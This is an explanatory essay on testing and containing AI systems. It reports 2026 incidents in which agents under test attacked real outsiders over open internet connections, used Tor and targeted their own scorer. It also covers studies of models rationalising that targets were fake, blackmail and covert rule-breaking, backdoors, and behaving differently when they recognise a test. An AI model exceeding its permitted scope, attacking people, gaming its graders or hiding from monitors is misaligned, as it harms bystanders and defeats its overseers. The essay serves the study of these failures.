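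That is partly hindsight. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and open internet access was standard in its cyber tests. It now says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also had some warning. On July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. Its other evaluations already had fine-grained controls on network access.

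Out-Law, a legal news service, points out that the institute also had not told the agents what they must not do online. It had not been clear that models needed such instructions after alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended.

### Detection, shutdown and a faulty prompt

On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. They ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI, by comparison, began stopping its runs five and a half hours after the alert of July 19.

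The shutdown was fast, but it came three days after the behavior began. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent in the worst case stopped only when it used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the general monitoring might have taken longer to detect it. After the incident, UK AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behavior it might have overlooked.

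Investigators also found that, in some runs, a faulty prompt barred the agent from the network it needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 runs with such prompts. As in OpenAI's test, an impossible task seems to have pushed agents toward illegitimate solutions. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

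In response, the institute now requires staff to justify giving a test internet access, which used to be the default, and is adding finer controls to its cyber ranges. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action while the test is running. When designing tests, it will assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and it will check that each task has a permitted solution. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) added that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

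Outside testing may since have become harder to arrange. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had not given the institute its newest model before release, though nobody has shown that the incident was the reason.

### Realism against isolation

The institute opened the connection because a real attacker would have one and because agents needed it to download tools. If a model fails without internet access, testers can't tell whether it lacks the skill or only the tools, and they may declare a dangerous model safe. But an open connection exposes people outside the test to whatever the model can do.

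Flight testers faced a milder version of this problem. The air over a desert behaves like the air over a city, so NASA could move a dangerous flight away from people without removing anything the aircraft needed. A cyber test is harder to isolate because the internet consists largely of other people's computers and the people who use them, and removing them from the test also removes much of what an attacker would exploit.

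Testers can compromise by allowing only certain sites, supplying stored copies of web pages or simulating the internet. Simulation is the safest of these, but it may change the behavior testers want to measure. The post that held the X-48 model in a wind tunnel also affected measurements, by disturbing the air, but engineers could correct for it because a post has the same effect every time. Testers can't rely on that consistency with an AI model, which can detect a simulation and choose how to respond.

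Even a real sandbox contains clues about who runs it. In April 2026, the institute described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and put together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

How much realism a test needs depends on its purpose. To measure hacking skill, testers need working tools and targets that respond as real ones would. To learn whether a model will hold back from harming people, they need the model to believe the people are real. A convincing fake would be enough, but more capable models are harder to fool.

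### Replaying the incident

The institute tried to find out what Mythos 5 had believed about its victim. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues went back to the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from the summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from it, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

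They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI model simulated responses from GitHub and other services. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in every trial. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it still continued in 3 of 25 trials. These counts include preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. The notice was in the model's own summary, where it may influence the model less than an instruction from a user would.

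Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 often defended its actions with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers identified 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid. The most common was that the project contained a file for Claude, an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use one. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the correct year. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 also made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an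 unlikely cause.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. They admit that their evidence about training is indirect.

A simpler explanation for the replays is that Mythos 5 recognized them as fake and correctly expected no harm. But Anthropic had found similar behavior in a transcript from the real internet. In September, it published an analysis of its own incidents, including the one in which Mythos 5 released a malicious software package. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from that run, and the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack.

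Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. This made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company withdrew its earlier claim that Claude had attacked because Claude believed the targets were simulated, and said it should not have relied on the model's own account.

The same reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new program that reads a model's reasoning afterward to look for reckless behavior. The program would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's arguments that nothing was real.

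### Why newer models attacked less

The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, with 200 to 500 runs per model. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so | Stated that its tool results were fake |
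|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
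| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but OpenAI's got worse with each release. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because it usually wrote that the results it was getting were fake. GPT-5.5's perfect score is not very reassuring. The model held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles that a more capable model might overcome.

The results also show how little Anthropic's earlier tests had revealed. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in the institute's scenarios Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often. The real gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

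Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its conduct in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45 percent of the time. Anthropic's newer Claude models did both much more often, so the institute could not say whether they had become safer or had only become better at spotting tests.

A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated may act worse than it would in reality, because it expects no one to be harmed, while a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may act better. A single simulated test can raise both suspicions, so its result may be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

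Models sometimes have the first suspicion during real work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that puts this at 0.76 percent of internal traffic. They advise testers to take bad behavior seriously even when a model has said that nothing is real.

### Experiments on whether the suspicion matters

By 2025, models could often tell when they were being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

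In another experiment that year, described in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers told it to first consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it said the situation was a test.

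The difference is large, but the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else in its reasoning could have affected both the conclusion and the choice. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues came closer to showing cause and effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Their training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. They also found causal evidence that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common and unawareness made them more common. Some of the training's apparent benefit may therefore have come from the model's awareness that it was being tested.

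By 2026, developers were checking their models' internal workings as well as their written output for signs that the models suspected a test. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy, where testers most need a reliable result.

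For its later models, Anthropic scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of awareness inside the model were connected to a particular choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company did not estimate the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior.

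This objection is fair. If the scores are right, awareness affected some choice in more than two fifths of the transcripts, and readers cannot tell whether it made the model more careful or more reckless. Testers would like to see *evaluation invariance*, meaning that a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Even if an invariant model recognized every test, the results would not be misleading.

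### What a good result can mean

A model may behave well in a test because it has learned not to harm people, because it recognized the test, or because it would have used harmful means to finish the task but had none available.

Anthropic thinks better training at least partly explains its newer models' behavior. It measured biased reasoning with a separate test that it had kept out of training, and the newer models did best. Adding more alignment exercises to training also improved the results, which is evidence that training caused the improvement. But a model might recognize that this is a test too.

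The institute's replays somewhat support the view that recognizing a test matters. Opus 5.5 never attacked in them, and the researchers think this may be partly because it reasoned more about being in a test. Recognition is probably not the whole explanation, since the newer models mostly cited scope and harm as their reasons for stopping. But stated reasons are weak evidence, because Mythos 5 gave so many bad ones.

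The results also depend on the scenario. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 percent of the institute's runs, but took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs in Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident. The two tests counted different things, and Anthropic's could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions there only after correctly stating that its surroundings were simulated. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what the model would do on the real internet.

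If a model suspects it is being tested, a large test can also provide much less evidence than its size suggests. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs. If it believed every run was real, and the runs were independent, its true attack rate is very probably below 1 percent. But suppose, for illustration, that it suspected a test in 90 percent of the runs and always behaves well when it suspects one. Then only 30 runs would show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and 30 runs without an attack cannot rule out an attack rate of nearly 10 percent.

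The same doubt applies to older results. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by four models. The institute could get a more direct answer by giving a newer model the open connection that Mythos 5 had, but that would again put strangers at risk.

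## Whether an isolated test can contain an AI system's riskiest capabilities

Testers can protect people outside the test by running the AI model in a locked room, on computers with no network cable or radio. A model isolated this way cannot break into a company on another continent, and somebody can unplug the computers it runs on. Testers can also limit who uses the model, how long it runs and how much computing power it gets.

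This would be the AI equivalent of physical containment, in which a vehicle lacks the energy to leave its range. The OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents are not evidence against it, because in each case people had left the test environment connected to the internet in some way.

Testers can also save the exact state of a computer test and restart it from that point with one detail changed, as the UK institute did when it replayed Mythos 5's attack. Flight tests cannot be restarted this way, so NASA could not rerun the X-43A's flight from just before its rocket began to roll.

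The weak point of an isolated test is the people who have to keep the computer disconnected. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) warned that developers may add connections to get around technical problems. It distinguished light containment, which takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library, from heavy containment, which severely hinders the work. It judged light containment enough for the research of 2016, but probably not for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. A company that chooses heavy containment works more slowly on every test, and its competitors may not choose it.

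### What has to come out

A test is useful only if somebody learns the result. The philosopher David Chalmers concluded that a completely leakproof system would be "impossible, or at least pointless," as Yampolskiy (2020) notes in *On Controllability of AI*. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an Oracle AI, which only answers questions. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Such an AI can affect the world through the people who read its answers and act on them.

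How much information has to leave an isolated test depends on what testers want to know. Twenty yes-or-no results can form only about a million different messages (2²⁰), and testers can fix the meaning of each beforehand. A page of English could contain any of far more messages than anyone could check in advance. Testers need a single yes or no to learn whether a model can solve a hacking task, but they have to read its reasoning, as the outside investigators at OpenAI did, to learn why it attacked someone. Babcock and colleagues accepted that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers would stop it from persuading people to release it, but thought the limit would make the AI much less useful and harder to study.

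There is little direct evidence that reading a model's output is dangerous. Babcock and colleagues cite role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, played a confined AI and persuaded people playing its guards to let it out, although they had a financial reason to refuse. Others later repeated the result. Because people played both parts, the games show that guards can give in to a person, but not whether they would give in to an AI.

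Babcock and colleagues also noted that testers have to choose how strongly to contain a system before they know what it can do, so a test meant to show whether testing is safe may itself be unsafe. They imagined an AI rewarded only for high scores in a Super Mario game. It would treat bugs in the game as part of its world and might work outward from the game to the computer running it. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents targeted the program that scored their test.

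### The proof that containment is impossible

A program that could inspect any AI system and tell whether it was dangerous would solve this problem. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal publication 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no such program can exist.

The argument starts from Alan Turing's work on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program, with a given input, will finish or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and finish if the checker predicted that it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong either way.

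Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program when it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires a harm checker, and they show in four steps that one cannot exist.

1. Suppose a harm checker exists, and always gives the correct answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
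3. Running T in isolation hurts nobody. The new program is therefore harmful if T finishes, and harmless if T runs forever.
4. Give the new program to the harm checker. Its answer reveals whether T finishes. Since T could be any program, the harm checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, would take the state of the world as its input, and would have some way to harm people. The paper concludes that nobody can compute whether to let such a system run.

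The proof about harm checkers is sound, but Yampolskiy points out that it applies only to a checker that has to be right about every possible program. A program that prints the number 7 and stops is plainly harmless, and engineers have proved much more complicated programs correct, including some that schedule trains.

One of the paper's own examples now illustrates this reply well. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general method can identify every busy beaver. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody had yet managed to analyze about 40 programs with five internal states. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof covering nearly 17 trillion programs. The general problem is still undecidable, and the six-state case is far harder.

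Their definition of containment also requires a perfect filter, one that blocks everything harmful and nothing else. Testers can accept a cruder filter, such as a disconnected computer, which blocks every message without anyone having to predict what the program would have sent. The proof even relies on this kind of containment, because step 3 assumes that an isolated program cannot hurt anyone. The halting problem also doesn't prevent anyone from analyzing a run with a fixed limit. A tester can find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

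Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that engineers can verify only highly restricted programs, and that an AI able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted that much. They acknowledge that people run billions of unverified programs without disaster, but doubt that a superintelligence would be as safe in practice. That doubt is reasonable, though it does not follow from their proof.

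They also make a broader claim based on Rice's theorem, under which no general method can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. They apply the theorem to traits such as intelligence. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes this, arguing that the theorem does not cover every trait a machine might have.

So no universal scanner can clear AI systems for release. Developers have to justify releasing each system based on its own details, or rely on barriers that work whatever the system does.

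### Hacking and biology

A barrier also limits what testers can measure, more for some capabilities than for others. Hacking is well suited to closed testing because a copy of a program has the same flaws as the original. Testers can give a model copies of real software on a simulated network and see whether it finds flaws, turns them into attacks and moves from one machine to another.

Isolated tests have to leave out live websites, other people's accounts, and strangers whom a model might deceive. Agents exploited all three in July. Leaving out strangers makes a model look less dangerous than it is, but a simulated network may also lack defenders who would notice an attack and respond, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Testers cannot simply add a safety factor, because they do not know which error is larger.

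In biology, the main worry is that a model might help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. Testers can ask a model written questions without connecting it to anything, and leading models have outperformed experts on such questions. But to make a virus, a novice also has to recognize healthy cells, keep samples sterile and notice when the model is wrong.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how LLM assistance affects novices doing real laboratory work with harmless materials. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. They measured out small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus that makes cells glow green, and measured RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks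 formed a core sequence imitating the construction of a virus from a known genetic code.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received goals but no methods, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

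The models did not help more people finish. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. But the models did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the AI group, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

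With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

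This test was also well isolated. The participants had agreed to take part, they worked in a proper laboratory, and the virus was harmless. But the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The result was also out of date when they published it in February 2026, because developers had released stronger models. A written test takes hours and can cover each new model, but it would probably have overstated how much these models helped novices.

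### Persuasion, AI research and long-running autonomy

Persuasion is harder to isolate because testers need people to persuade. They can recruit volunteers, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models, and the researchers measured how far the participants' opinions moved. How developers had trained and prompted a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size did.

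Such a test can measure how one conversation affects a person who knows they are in a study, but not what a model might achieve over months with someone who trusts it or does not know it is an AI. To measure that, researchers would have to deceive people who had not agreed to it, and those people would be in the same position as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured.

Automated AI research can run almost entirely on disconnected computers. Testers can give an agent some code, data and a fixed amount of computing power, and measure how much the agent improves a model. The result depends heavily on the limits they choose. In *RE-Bench* (2024), METR compared agents with human experts on seven research tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32 hours. Those agents are now old, but the choice of time limit could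 still mislead testers today.

A closed test also leaves out the cycle that makes automated research risky, in which each improved model could help build the next, so it measures only the first step. Testers could include the cycle, but they would then end up with a different system from the one they decided was safe to test.

Tests of long-running autonomy are similarly limited by their length. A hundred ten-hour runs do not show what an agent would do in its eleventh hour. Testers can measure whether an agent follows its instructions and recovers from mistakes over a long simulated task, but they cannot easily include customers, competitors and officials who respond to what it does. Testing agents one at a time also shows little about how they behave in groups. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only after they had begun working together.

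### Small and deliberately flawed models

Testers can also reduce the danger by testing a less capable model, much as NASA flew a small F-15 before anyone spun a full-size one. NASA used dynamic scaling to convert the small aircraft's motion into the full-size one's. AI developers have *scaling laws*, which look similar.

These predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

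L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. They estimated α at 0.34, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the part of the loss that depends on N by about 2.2 (10^0.34). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar prediction, which accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

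But loss is an average over all the text, so it would hardly change if a larger model behaved completely differently at one word in a million, even if that word began an attack.

A smooth improvement in a model's accuracy can also produce a sudden change in what it can finish. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes about 1 percent of its attempts. At 90 percent per step it finishes 12 percent, and at 97 percent, 54 percent. Testers who saw only the weakest of these models might conclude that models could not do the task.

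Engineers can convert a small aircraft's motion to that of a full-size one because the same laws of motion govern both and they know which quantities matter. Nobody has equivalent equations for how an AI model behaves. AI models of different sizes usually also differ in their training, so researchers often cannot tell which difference changed the behavior.

Some researchers deliberately give a model a flaw so that they know what to look for. A common choice is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger. In backdoor experiments, one result held across model sizes but another did not.

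The result that held from smaller models to larger ones was the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added documents to the training text that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that 250 documents were enough for every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers did not know whether the pattern would hold for much larger models or more complicated behavior.

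The result on removing backdoors did not carry over from small models to large ones. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, then applied standard safety training. The backdoors survived best in the largest models, so anyone who had tried the safety training only on small models would have overestimated how well it worked.

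Behavior also does not change steadily from one model to the next. In the UK institute's comparison, Claude Mythos 5 behaved worse than its own successors and Claude Opus 4.8. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have generally been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. That may be right as a broad trend, but a developer could not have used it to predict Mythos 5's behavior.

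### The first critical try

Researchers can plant only the flaws they think of. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagree about whether planting flaws and running other early experiments can prepare people for the first truly dangerous system.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try," the first time they run a system that can kill everyone and will do so if badly aligned. He accepts that they can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand. But nobody can train a system by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so good behavior learned in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. He expects the dangerous conditions to differ drastically from the safe ones, because a more intelligent system has new options. Some problems may not appear at safe levels of ability, and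 others may return after a first fix.

His main example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He guesses that about half of all alignment problems will first appear after this one. Researchers could try to create those later problems early, in a laboratory. For this to work, he argues, they would have to foresee all of them, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still worked on the real system.

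Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that there will be a first critical try but rejects the idea that people cannot learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He says Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. He expects AI systems to become more intelligent gradually, with developers continuing to train them along the way. He also thinks researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. Solving it would let them study the other problems it hides, and if they can't solve it, they are doomed regardless of those problems. He worries more about institutions, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment and so may not feel forced to solve it until too late.

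Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the idea of a first critical try to the first time an AI could take over the world if it tried. Before that point, people can rely on limits to what the AI can do, such as containment, but after it their safety depends on what the AI chooses to do. He thinks people should try to prevent any single system from ever reaching that point, but that this would be harder with a group of cooperating systems. He also points out that people landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after practicing in similar conditions with less at stake.

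Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from spaceflight. It describes the loss of NASA's Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the spacecraft was due to enter orbit around Mars. The likely cause was fuel and oxidizer vapor that leaked past a valve, collected in the fuel lines during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test the spacecraft in a vacuum chamber, but not for 11 months without gravity. Unfamiliar conditions also contributed to the loss of the first X-43A, but NASA had two more and could try again.

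Examples like these can support either side. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* criticizes the book, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, for discussing accidents with reactors and spacecraft without mentioning the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, several commenters concluded that both sides expect early experiments to teach researchers something, but disagree about whether it will be enough. Nobody can yet calculate the answer, for the same reason that nobody can calculate a large model's behavior from a small one's.

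The events of July 2026 fit parts of both arguments. As Christiano would expect, models attacked outsiders before they were capable of a catastrophe, and developers changed their tests as a result. But OpenAI's agents soon got around the first repair of the package store, a small example of a problem that returns after a fix. Developers also cannot be sure how much they have solved since then, because newer models may behave well partly because they recognize that they are being tested.

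Some researchers have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. His new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. The article also describes a wider move away from the view, common in the 2010s, that people might have to solve alignment on the first try.

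Trial and error can make tests less reliable. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog favors catching and correcting failures as they arise, but warns that developers who use the same tests many times will begin selecting for models that get past them. NASA could repeat a spin test without this risk. The essay's author still expects that developers could build about six safeguards that no model could defeat all at once, but does not guarantee it.
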